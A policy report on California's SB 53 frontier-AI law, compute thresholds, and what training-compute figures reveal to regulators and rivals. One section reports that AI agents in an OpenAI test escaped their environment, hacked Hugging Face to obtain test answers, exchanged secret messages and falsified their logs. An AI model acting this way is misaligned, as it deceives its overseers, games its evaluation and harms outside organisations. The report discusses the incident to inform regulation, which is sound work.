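*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes the law as a system that relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and on government bodies to check their claims. But SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification to determine which companies are covered. The legislature seems to have anticipated this problem, since it requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the definitions, and to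 consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

### What covered status reveals

If a developer says that a model is a frontier model under SB 53, readers know that its training used more than 10^26 FLOP, but not how much more.

A published framework can also reveal that a company has an unannounced model. If a company with more than $500 million in revenue publishes its first framework and says that the law requires it to, a rival can conclude that the company has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP or has started training one.

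A rival would learn more from a change in status. Suppose a developer says that a model is not covered, and later says that a new version with more reinforcement learning on the same base model is covered. The rival would then know that the first version took at most 10^26 FLOP and that the new one took more.

These inferences work only if the developer says that the law applies. A system card alone is poor evidence that it does, because the leading developers published safety documents before any law required them to, and their voluntary frameworks were already common practice in 2025, according to the legislature's findings. By Anthropic's account of its compute, SB 53 did not require transparency reports for most of the Claude models released in 2026. Readers who took every safety report as a sign that the law applied would have overestimated the compute behind many of those models.

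### An example: GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it believed it had complied. The dispute involved two documents the company had published, its safety framework (the Preparedness Framework) and the model's safety report. OpenAI said a statement in the report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in the framework. The authorities would neither confirm nor deny that they were investigating.

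The watchdog could make its accusation without seeing any confidential information, which shows how outsiders can use the disclosures. The case doesn't establish how much compute the model used. OpenAI's statement that it had complied could mean that it followed its framework, or that the model was below 10^26 FLOP and the duties didn't apply to it.

If the model was above the line, SB 53 required its report to give a rival at least:

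- a summary of OpenAI's assessments of catastrophic risk
- a summary of the results, which indicates how capable the model is in areas such as hacking or biological weapons
- the extent of outside evaluators' involvement
- the other steps OpenAI took to follow its framework
- the release date, intended uses and other basic facts

The law did not require the report to give:

- the training compute, or the parameters and tokens needed to calculate it
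- the chips used, or the time and money spent on training
- the training methods, or the compute spent on each stage
- results in areas unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as ordinary programming
- anything about more capable models that OpenAI had not released

The risk results are probably the most useful part to a rival, because it can test its own models and see whether it is behind, but they don't show how to catch up. Once a model is on sale, a rival can also test it directly, though the developer's safeguards may block some of the most dangerous tasks. Rivals may therefore learn less from the law about a released model's abilities than the public learns about how the developer tested and managed its risks.

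### The incident that no one had to report

The first well-known case involving the law's confidential disclosure rules came in summer 2026. During an internal hacking test at OpenAI, AI agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the test's answers. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased OpenAI model.

Arnold and Llerena doubted that SB 53 required OpenAI to report this incident. Nobody had died or been injured, so it could only qualify as deception of the developer. The agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, and the test was not designed to make them attack a real company, but it was hard to show that the incident had materially increased catastrophic risk. They objected that the law requires too much evidence before a report is due. Officials often need the details of an incident to judge whether it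 involved deception or shows a greater danger, and incident reporting is meant to provide those details.

At a state hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Later that month, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation which found that the agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. This strengthens the case that the agents deceived OpenAI, but the question of catastrophic risk is still unresolved. Mission Local reported that the law also did not cover incidents at Anthropic and Meta in which models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

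A report under SB 53 would have revealed much less than OpenAI and the investigators did. The state's form requires only the event's date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. METR and Redwood had access to OpenAI's systems only because OpenAI allowed it, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

It is also unclear how well companies are following the rest of the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Much of the reporting is confidential, so the public cannot check by counting the reports filed with the state.

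OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The lawsuit could reveal internal records that SB 53 does not require anyone to file.

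### New York, Illinois and California's next steps

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect at the start of 2027, follow the same general model of published frameworks and confidential incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of the three laws, supports this model because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The law firm Akerman likened the Illinois law to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves the public to judge it.

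New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, while California generally allows 15 days. But all three states define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena point out, so the doubts about the OpenAI hack would arise in New York too. New York has also opened registration for large frontier developers, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Registration shows the state which companies consider themselves covered, which California has no procedure for finding out, but registration alone does not give New York a compute total.

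Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check a company's claims against internal evidence that rivals never see. SB 53 does not require such audits, although SB 1047, the broader California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits.

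California may now move in that direction. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) includes recommendations for state safety standards, wider incident reporting, and independent testing during training as well as before and after release. Outside testers could then examine a model while it is still secret, months before SB 53 requires its developer to publish anything about it.

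## What can a regulator do with a compute figure?

A regulator can use a compute figure to decide which models to examine more closely, often before the developer has finished training them. The figure can't show whether a model is dangerous, because two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in what they can do and how well their safeguards work. It is most informative alongside test results, which show how much ability the developer got from the compute.

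### Choosing which models to examine

Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes time, expert staff and access to the model, and no regulator could do it for every model released. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend a compute threshold as an initial filter. The regulator would examine the models above it and use the results to decide what the developer must do. Heim and Koessler would also allow precautionary safety measures based on compute alone, as long as the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary. They think most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute at all.

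A high threshold can also exempt small companies, academics and individual researchers, because cutting-edge training runs cost millions of dollars, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* notes that SB 53 applies to only a handful of companies.

For this purpose, the regulator only needs to know whether a model is above the threshold. The Institute's article describes other uses where the size of the figure matters. A court could treat a model's training compute as evidence of whether its developer should have foreseen some harm, and an agency could use it when assessing a threat to national security. Neither use requires a legal threshold.

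### Getting a warning and planning tests

Developers can estimate training compute as soon as they know how many chips they will use and for how long. Suppose a company reserves 50,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip runs at the 400 trillion FLOP/s that Meta achieved with Llama 3.1:

50,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

A regulator that receives this estimate on the first day has three months to find suitable experts and arrange access to the model. Test results can't come this early, because testers need at least a partly trained model.

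The estimate can also help the regulator decide when to test. Developers save copies of a model during training, and testers could examine a copy each time the total compute doubles. In this example, training would pass 10^25 FLOP on about day 6, and then 2, 4, 8 and 16 × 10^25 on days 11, 23, 45 and 90. Evenly spaced tests would be too far apart early in the run, when the total doubles fastest.

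One reason to test during training is that some abilities seem to appear suddenly. According to the Institute's article, early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP and kept improving with scale. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for getting closer to the right answer. But according to the article, people often care about all-or-nothing results, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. Either way, nobody can reliably predict the next jump from a compute total. A regulator can use the total to space out tests, but not to decide which dangerous ability to look for.

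### Finding models that nobody notified

A regulator can also use a compute figure to estimate how many chips a developer needed. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take about 32,000 of these chips. If the developer rents them, the cloud provider knows how many it used and for how long. Heim and Koessler count this as an advantage of compute, since a provider could confirm a customer's usage without revealing the customer's technical secrets.

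A regulator could use such records to rule out a large run by a company that never had enough chips. If the records showed 32,000 busy chips, the regulator would have good reason to ask what they were doing, but it couldn't prove that a large run took place, because the chips might have been answering users' questions or running many small experiments.

This method gets weaker as training becomes more efficient. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only about 3,200 chips for the same 90 days, and many more companies have that many. A company that owns its data centres also has no cloud provider to confirm what it reports.

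### Telling scale from better methods

A regulator that knows a model's training compute and its test results can estimate how much of a developer's progress comes from using more compute and how much from using it better. Researchers combine the two in "effective compute", the amount of compute that would have produced the same model with older methods:

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × growth in algorithmic efficiency

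Suppose a developer's new model used 10^26 FLOP and its previous one used 5 × 10^25, so training compute doubled. Tests suggest that the old methods would have needed 10^27 FLOP to match the new model's performance. That is 20 times the previous model's compute, so effective compute rose 20-fold. Better methods must then account for a factor of ten, or about 77% of the progress on a logarithmic scale.

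The 10^27 figure is hard to work out. Nobody has trained that model with the old methods, so someone has to extrapolate from smaller ones, probably with data that only the developer has. The factor of ten is the improvement that compute doesn't explain, so it could include better training data, or practice on material that resembles the tests. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better guide to risk than training compute, but much harder to measure.

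If AI progress comes mainly from scale, a government can slow it by limiting access to chips, and the most capable models will usually be those trained with the most compute. If it comes mainly from better methods, chip limits slow it less, and a regulator has to watch smaller training runs more closely.

Some proposals would require a figure other than training compute. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) suggests that states could pass laws to slow AI development, for example by limiting the percentage of a company's compute that goes to research and development. A regulator enforcing such a limit would need to know how the company used all its chips, and the training compute of its latest model would account for only a small part of that use.

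### The argument over compute thresholds

Compute is the most common way for laws to define frontier models, according to Third Way's *What are frontier AI models*. Heim and Koessler support using it as a first filter, though they call it a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm. They argue that a first filter has to work early and with little effort, and that better measures don't. Capability tests come too late, risk is too difficult to estimate, and nobody can count a model's users before its release.

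Another argument for a compute threshold is that it is hard to evade, because a developer that trains with less compute to stay below it will generally get a less capable and less risky model. That is true if the developer's methods stay the same. A developer whose methods have improved can stay below the threshold and still release a better model than last year's, without trying to evade it.

The AI researcher Sara Hooker criticised compute thresholds in a 2024 paper. According to Heim and Koessler, she questioned whether compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. They agreed that these challenges were relevant, but thought her paper lacked nuance about what thresholds are for and described existing rules inaccurately.

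Using compute as a filter is a good answer to the complaint that it measures risk imprecisely, because including a few harmless models only wastes some of the regulator's effort. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, and there is growing evidence that this can happen.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that, by outside estimates, only a few models were above SB 53's threshold in October 2025. DeepSeek's latest models were not among them. In tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, DeepSeek's models were far more vulnerable than similar OpenAI and Anthropic models to hijacking and to jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules). These results are evidence about safeguards more than capability, and they show that a model can be riskier than a competitor for reasons unrelated to compute.

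In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available AI models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads from device to device. This is worrying for supporters of compute thresholds. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) consider the demonstration more concerning than OpenAI's escaped agents, and call for independent incident reporting that also covers publicly available models. People can download these models and run them without the developer's knowledge, so a report from the developer would reveal little about how they are being used.

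Heim and Koessler would leave some of the dangers of low-compute models to other regulations. That makes sense for specialised models, such as one that predicts the effects of toxins, but is less convincing for models that anyone can adapt to many purposes. In its findings in SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, California's legislature accepts that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

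Hooker's warning about obsolescence has held up better than Heim and Koessler's expectation that the link between compute and risk might weaken only gradually. The warning is a reason to change the threshold or add other tests, but regulators still need to collect the figures to see how far the link has weakened.

### How fast a threshold goes out of date

If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability after t years is:

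C(t) = C(0) / g^t

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a result that took 10^26 FLOP will take a ninth as much, about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, two years later. A regulator that kept its threshold at 10^26 FLOP would then miss models with almost nine times the effective compute it originally meant to catch.

The right value of g is uncertain. The Institute's article uses older research in which efficiency doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5-fold a year. The 2026 estimates range from 3 to 60. The table shows how the compute needed for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fall.

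| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 30 months |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The last row is hard to believe as a forecast. It would mean that in two years a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model with less than a tenth of the compute used for GPT-3 in 2020. Efficiency gains have been much smaller for very small models, so the highest rates probably don't hold at that scale. But even the slower rates would make a threshold outdated within a few years, and Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that California's already is.

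Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, would bring in models such as Llama 3.1 405B. The change would offset about two years of progress at the threefold rate, or seven months at the highest rate, after which the state would have to lower the threshold again.

There are also reasons to raise a threshold. Heim and Koessler would do so if research showed that the models just above it posed little risk. They also point out that as computing gets cheaper, more small developers will pass a fixed threshold, which makes the rules more burdensome and oversight more expensive.

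A fixed compute threshold can be too low and too high at the same time. Heim and Koessler found that the compute used in large training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. If that continued for two years and efficiency improved threefold a year, a developer that started at 10^26 FLOP would reach 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, and others could match its original model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. More models would exceed the threshold each year while the models below it became more capable, and no single new threshold would solve both problems.

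An early version of California's SB 1047 covered any model trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, and any model expected to be about as capable as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The second test would have adjusted the threshold automatically, because an efficient model could have qualified with much less compute. Lawmakers later removed that test and added a requirement that the compute cost more than $100 million, according to thezvi's newsletter post *SB 1047 Is Weakened*.

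The cost requirement would instead have raised the compute threshold as compute became cheaper. If $100 million bought 10^26 FLOP one year and 2 × 10^26 a few years later, a model trained in the later year would have needed more than 2 × 10^26 to qualify. The original version also had a drawback, because the developer would have had to judge what a hypothetical 2024 model could do. SB 53 includes neither the cost requirement nor the comparison with a 2024 model.

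### What belongs in the total

A regulator can compare compute figures only if developers count the same things. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that there was no standard method, but thought the details weren't critical because compute was growing fourfold a year. That is reasonable for following a trend, but not for judging a model close to the threshold, where a difference of a few per cent can determine whether the law applies.

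Heim and Koessler had three reasons for counting only pretraining compute. Later training stages were small in 2024, the known scaling laws described pretraining, and many companies repeatedly fine-tune the same model, which makes constant recounting impractical. But leaving out reinforcement learning, one of those later stages, can now determine whether a law applies.

Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 9 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, and that the second figure divides in the same way as Xiaomi's costs did for MiMo. Updating the model then takes about 3.9 × 10^25, while generating and grading its attempts take the rest. The developer could arrive at three totals:

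- 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining alone
- 9.9 × 10^25 if it also counts updating the model, but treats the rest as inference
- 1.5 × 10^26 if it counts everything

Only the last total is above 10^26 operations. It also best fits the EU's rules, which count all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before its release. SB 53 includes reinforcement learning but does not list its parts.

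Because only the EU's rules mention the compute used to generate private synthetic data, a developer could correctly report a higher total to the EU than it uses under California's rules. A regulator that compared two developers' totals without checking whether both included synthetic data might think one developer was more efficient when it had only left out that compute.

Distillation trains a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of a more capable "teacher". Suppose the teacher took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and has 200 billion active parameters. Generating 10 trillion tokens with it takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and training a student model with 20 billion active parameters on that text takes another 1.2 × 10^24. The student's total is 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 3% of the teacher's training compute and below both the EU and California thresholds.

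The student model may still have learned much of what the teacher can do. Adding the teacher's compute to the student's total would account for this, but it would count the same training run again for every student. A company that distilled a rival's model also might not know the teacher's figure. Testing the student is a better solution, although the regulator first has to know that it needs testing.

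Leaving abandoned runs out of the total makes sense if the aim is to predict what the finished model can do, since a discarded run contributes nothing to its parameters. But developers often restart a failed run from a saved copy. If a run fails at 4 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer resumes from a copy saved at 3 × 10^25, then trains for another 8 × 10^25, the finished model has had 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP of training. Counting only the training after the restart would put it below 10^26.

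A regulator that wants to know how fast a laboratory could advance should also ask how much compute it used on discarded experiments, because researchers learn from them which methods work. That figure should be reported separately, because including it in the model's total would make a laboratory with many failed experiments appear to have built a more powerful model.

**Inference.** Answering one question takes very little compute compared with training, but the Institute's article points out that inference for all users can eventually take far more. A model with 100 billion active parameters that produces a trillion tokens a day uses about 2 × 10^23 FLOP daily and would reach 10^26 in 500 days, with no change to the model or its training compute.

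Inference compute, the computation used to run a model after training, can change what people can do with the model. Many models solve harder problems when they can reason for longer before answering, and users can run several copies together. A regulator should therefore record how much inference compute testers allowed, along with the training compute. Otherwise a model may pass a test with little inference compute and then show a dangerous ability for a customer who pays for more.

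### California's proposed changes

California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 18 November 2026. Its recommendations would make compute less important in state law. The state would set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", according to the Governor. It could order companies to shut models down in an emergency, and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

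A standard that applied to every AI company wouldn't need a compute threshold. But the recommendations also call for independent oversight of "powerful AI models", and the state would need some way to decide which models those are. California still has to settle which companies the rules should cover as it puts SB 53 into practice, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues. Hashim and colleagues report that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January.

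Two recently signed laws could make the figures easier to check. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. An auditor with access to a developer's records could confirm how the developer calculated its training compute, a check that SB 53 does not require.

The governor's office cited dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. A lower compute threshold would not necessarily have made companies report them. Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that state officials considered the Hugging Face hack exempt from SB 53's reporting duty. If it was exempt because of the law's conditions on injury, deception or catastrophic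 risk, it would still have been exempt with a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In that case, California would also need to widen the law's definition of an incident to require companies to report such hacks.

### How regulators have used the information

Answers to the US Commerce Department's survey and notifications under the EU AI Act are confidential, so outsiders depend on what the authorities choose to say about them. Commerce's only known use of the survey was as a pilot for the quarterly reports, which never began. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, a range too wide to show what the companies had told it.

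In the EU, compute thresholds have a practical effect even if officials never examine the exact totals, because passing one can classify a model as having systemic risk, and providers of such models must report serious incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face hack. This incident report isn't evidence of how the AI Office uses the separate notices that a model has passed 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic later in the year also concerned safety incidents.

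GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation after such a report. It also found that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies their agents had hacked, and government evaluators. None of these sources needed a compute figure to discover the incidents.

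## What would a compute figure tell a rival that it does not already know?

A rival could use a model's exact training compute to estimate how many chips and how much money the training took. If it also tested the model, it could estimate how much more efficient the developer's methods are than its own, but it wouldn't learn what those methods are. How much of this would be new depends on the rival. Outside researchers lack compute estimates for nearly all of the past year's leading models, but competing laboratories and intelligence services may have sources that those researchers don't.

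### One figure, worked through

Suppose a developer announces that it trained its new model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and gives no other details. That is about eight times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

A rival might start with the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP/s. If the chips ran at 40% of that speed for 90 days, the developer needed:

3 × 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 7.776 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 97,500 chips

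Over 90 days, those chips would run for about 210 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run cost about $420 million.

The rival could also estimate the size of the model. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the rival needs one more assumption: the number of training tokens per parameter, r. Since D = r × N:

N ≈ √(C ÷ 6r)

A common rule of thumb, from DeepMind's work on Chinchilla, is 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers now use more, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. The table applies several ratios to the same 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

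| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6 trillion | 32 trillion |
| 39, as in Llama 3.1 405B | 1.1 trillion | 44 trillion |
| 100 | 0.7 trillion | 71 trillion |
| 1,300, as in Trinity Large | 0.2 trillion | 256 trillion |

The ratio varies 65-fold in this table, but the number of parameters varies only eightfold because it depends on the square root of the ratio. So even a poor guess at the ratio gives the rival a rough idea of the model's size. For a mixture-of-experts model, though, this estimate covers only the active parameters, and the whole model could be many times larger.

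### What the figure leaves open

The hardware estimate depends on the type of chip, the utilisation, the length of the run and the number format, none of which the developer announced. At the same utilisation, 195,000 H100s running for 45 days would do the same work as 97,500 running for 90 days.

The number format matters because chips work faster on less precise numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that used 8-bit numbers throughout would have needed only about 49,000 chips and $210 million. Our World in Data notes that Epoch AI's database counts an operation the same whatever the format. The database also counts a combined multiplication and addition as two FLOP, whereas some sources count it as one. If the developer counted it as one without saying so, the true figure in the usual units would be 6 × 10^26.

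The cost is even less certain. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues estimated the cost of a large training run using a price of $5.60 per H100-hour and a utilisation of 30%. Under those assumptions, the invented run would cost about $1.6 billion instead of $420 million. Prices also change, and according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the price of a chip-hour rose by about 30% between the start of that year and May.

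A total also doesn't show how the developer divided its compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. If half went to reinforcement learning, pretraining used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would have 1.1 trillion parameters instead of 1.6 trillion.

A rival can narrow some of this down using the model's price and the speed of its answers, which give some indication of how many active parameters it has. If the rival estimated 1 trillion, a compute figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would imply 50 trillion training tokens. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in backslashN's thread, reasoned similarly about some Claude models, starting from Anthropic's profit margins, but he still had to guess the number format, the utilisation and the ratio of tokens to parameters.

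### How far behind are the rival's methods?

The more valuable inference comes from comparing the compute figure with what the model can do. A laboratory that has trained many models of its own knows roughly how its results improve with compute. It can test the new model, estimate how much compute its own methods would need to match it, and divide:

efficiency gap = compute the rival would need ÷ compute the developer used

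Suppose the rival finds that it would need 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. The developer used 3 × 10^26, so the gap is a factor of four. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the rival can also express the gap as time:

years behind = ln(gap) ÷ ln(g)

With threefold improvement a year, the rival's methods are about 15 months behind. With tenfold improvement, they are about seven months behind.

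Before the announcement, the rival could see that the new model was better but not why. If the developer had announced 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP instead, the gap would be 1, meaning that the developer had used more compute but its methods were no better than the rival's. The rival's best response would then be to get more chips. A gap of four would be a reason to spend more on research, or to hire people who know how the developer did it. The test results are the same in both cases, so the rival can tell only from the compute figure whether its methods are behind.

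Like a regulator's estimate of effective compute, this calculation relies on extrapolating from smaller models. The rival's tests may also not measure what the developer was trying to improve, and a distilled model would look more efficient than it was.

The gap also doesn't show which stage of training gave the developer its advantage. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), citing Kaplan's article, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. In each case, later training made a difference that pretraining loss doesn't capture.

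The advantage could also come from the data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters. It attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of training data. A rival that saw only a large efficiency gap might spend a year looking for a better network design instead of improving its training data.

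Pretraining loss would help separate these explanations. Kaplan notes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining and doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. If a developer published its loss and its pretraining compute, a rival could compare the efficiency of that stage alone. This may be why laboratories have guarded their loss curves closely. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, ranks them among the laboratories' most sensitive research secrets because they reflect the quality of a company's data, model design and algorithms. But two companies' losses are comparable only if both measure them on the same text, and Radar Digital points out that OpenAI and Anthropic used different datasets.

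### A target, a proof and a recipe

A compute figure would give a rival a target to match or beat and some proof that something is feasible. It would not reveal enough about the methods for the rival to copy them.

Sastry and colleagues warned that compute figures could help competitors and foreign states understand how much they would have to invest to replicate a model, which would make the figures something like a target. For example, a laboratory that had planned a run of 10^26 FLOP might ask its investors for three times as much money after reading about a rival's run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

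But the target would mislead a rival whose methods need four times as much compute for the same result. If it used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, it would get a model the developer could have trained with 7.5 × 10^25. To match the developer's model with its existing methods, it would need about 390,000 H100s for 90 days, at a cost of $1.7 billion. If it relied on the published figure without estimating the efficiency gap, it would budget only a quarter of that.

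A compute figure can show a rival what is feasible. If a developer reports training a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the rival learns that some method reaches that model's level of capability with that much compute. That can justify a search for the method that might otherwise have looked hopeless, and it gives researchers a way to tell when they have caught up. The proof is most valuable when the figure is surprisingly low. If everyone had expected the model to take 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the rival would learn little about feasibility. An upper limit, such as the one McCandlish gave for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, can provide this proof without giving an exact target.

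A recipe requires much more information than a compute figure. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, discusses a proposed agreement between the US and China that would let each side see all of the other's AI research, such as training code, scaling curves and model designs. Each side could also run any experiment that the other's researchers could run. A rival with that access could find out which changes produced the fourfold gain and test them separately, while one that had only the number 3 × 10^26 could just confirm that the gain was possible.

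Sastry and colleagues make a similar distinction when they discuss what companies report to governments. They think the danger is greatest where the information gives insight into how to advance capabilities, which others could then rediscover faster than they could develop them independently. Safety test results and compute figures do much less of this than a description of the training method. (The US Commerce Department's proposed questions about current and planned training could have covered both.)

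### What outsiders can already estimate

The harm from a disclosure depends on how much it adds to what the reader already knew or could estimate. For training compute, the best public starting point is Epoch AI's database of more than 3,700 models.

If the developer gives no figure and Epoch lacks the inputs for either of the usual formulas, Epoch may estimate compute from the training cost or from how the model's benchmark results compare with those of other models.

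Epoch also grades its confidence in each estimate, and each grade has a 90% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value about nine times in ten. The table applies these ranges to the invented model, assuming that Epoch's central estimate is exactly right. The last column shows the efficiency gap for the rival that would need 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

| Epoch's grade | Typical evidence | Range of training compute (FLOP) | Efficiency gap |
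|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (within 3 times) | A technical paper gives the chips and days | 1 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^26 | 1.3 to 12 |
| Likely (within 10 times) | A detailed leak, a remark on a podcast or the size of a data centre | 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^27 | 0.4 to 40 |
| Speculative (within 31 times) | The compute of models with similar capabilities | 1 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^27 | 0.1 to 120 |

A gap below 1 would mean the rival's methods were better than the developer's. With a "likely" or "speculative" estimate, the rival therefore can't tell whether it is ahead or behind. An exact figure would let it work out the factor of four, subject to errors in its own testing and extrapolation. This is probably its largest gain from publication.

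Estimates of training compute based on benchmarks are also a poor way to measure a developer's efficiency, because they rest on the assumption that a model used about as much compute as other models with the same score. This builds in ordinary efficiency from the start, so anyone who used the estimates this way would tend to conclude that every developer was about average.

For many models, there is no compute estimate to improve on. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, writes that half the models are missing from Our World in Data's chart because researchers can't estimate their compute. None of the leading models on her timeline has a figure from its developer, and almost none from the past year has even a rough estimate. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also lists training compute among the subjects companies are least open about, and says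 market forces are unlikely to change that. Stanford HAI's remark that training compute "can be estimated independently" is therefore too optimistic for the models that rivals care about most.

An outsider could still estimate a model's compute by extending the industry trend, but a reported figure would be most informative where that trend fails. Epoch AI found that compute for the largest language-model training runs had grown four- to fivefold a year, though it has had little data on closed models since early 2025. Fourfold annual growth from Llama 3.1 405B in mid-2024 gives about 6 × 10^26 FLOP by mid-2026. That is more than six times the limit McCandlish gave for most of that year's Claude models, some of which advanced the frontier.

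Competing laboratories can estimate a rival's training compute better than Epoch AI can, because they know how their own models improve with compute and what similar training runs cost. They also track each other's capacity. Epoch AI cites an internal OpenAI memo that estimated Anthropic's data-centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, compared with OpenAI's own 1.9. Nobody outside these companies knows how good such estimates are for individual models, so OpenAI could learn little from a compute figure, while a company that has never trained a model on this scale could learn a lot, though it would also have the most trouble finding $420 million to act on it.

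### Electricity, spending and company filings

Other public sources reveal more about companies than about particular models. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had a total power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used these figures, and assumptions about which chips OpenAI used, to estimate that the company had the equivalent of about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100s on those dates. Press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 led to a broadly similar estimate for that year.

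A rival can use this to estimate the most compute a training run could have used. At 40% utilisation, 1.7 million H100s could perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. The invented run needs less than 6% of those chips. The rival could rule out a run of 10^28 FLOP in that time, but it couldn't tell whether the true figure was 3 × 10^26 or 3 × 10^27, because the company also uses its chips for research and to serve customers.

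Outsiders know less about the other leading developers. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic had the equivalent of at least 1 million H100s at the end of 2025, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. It is less sure about Google and Meta, which use many of their chips for things like serving cloud customers and choosing which posts and advertisements to show. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a public database, launched in September, with estimates of how much compute five top developers use for research, training and serving users.

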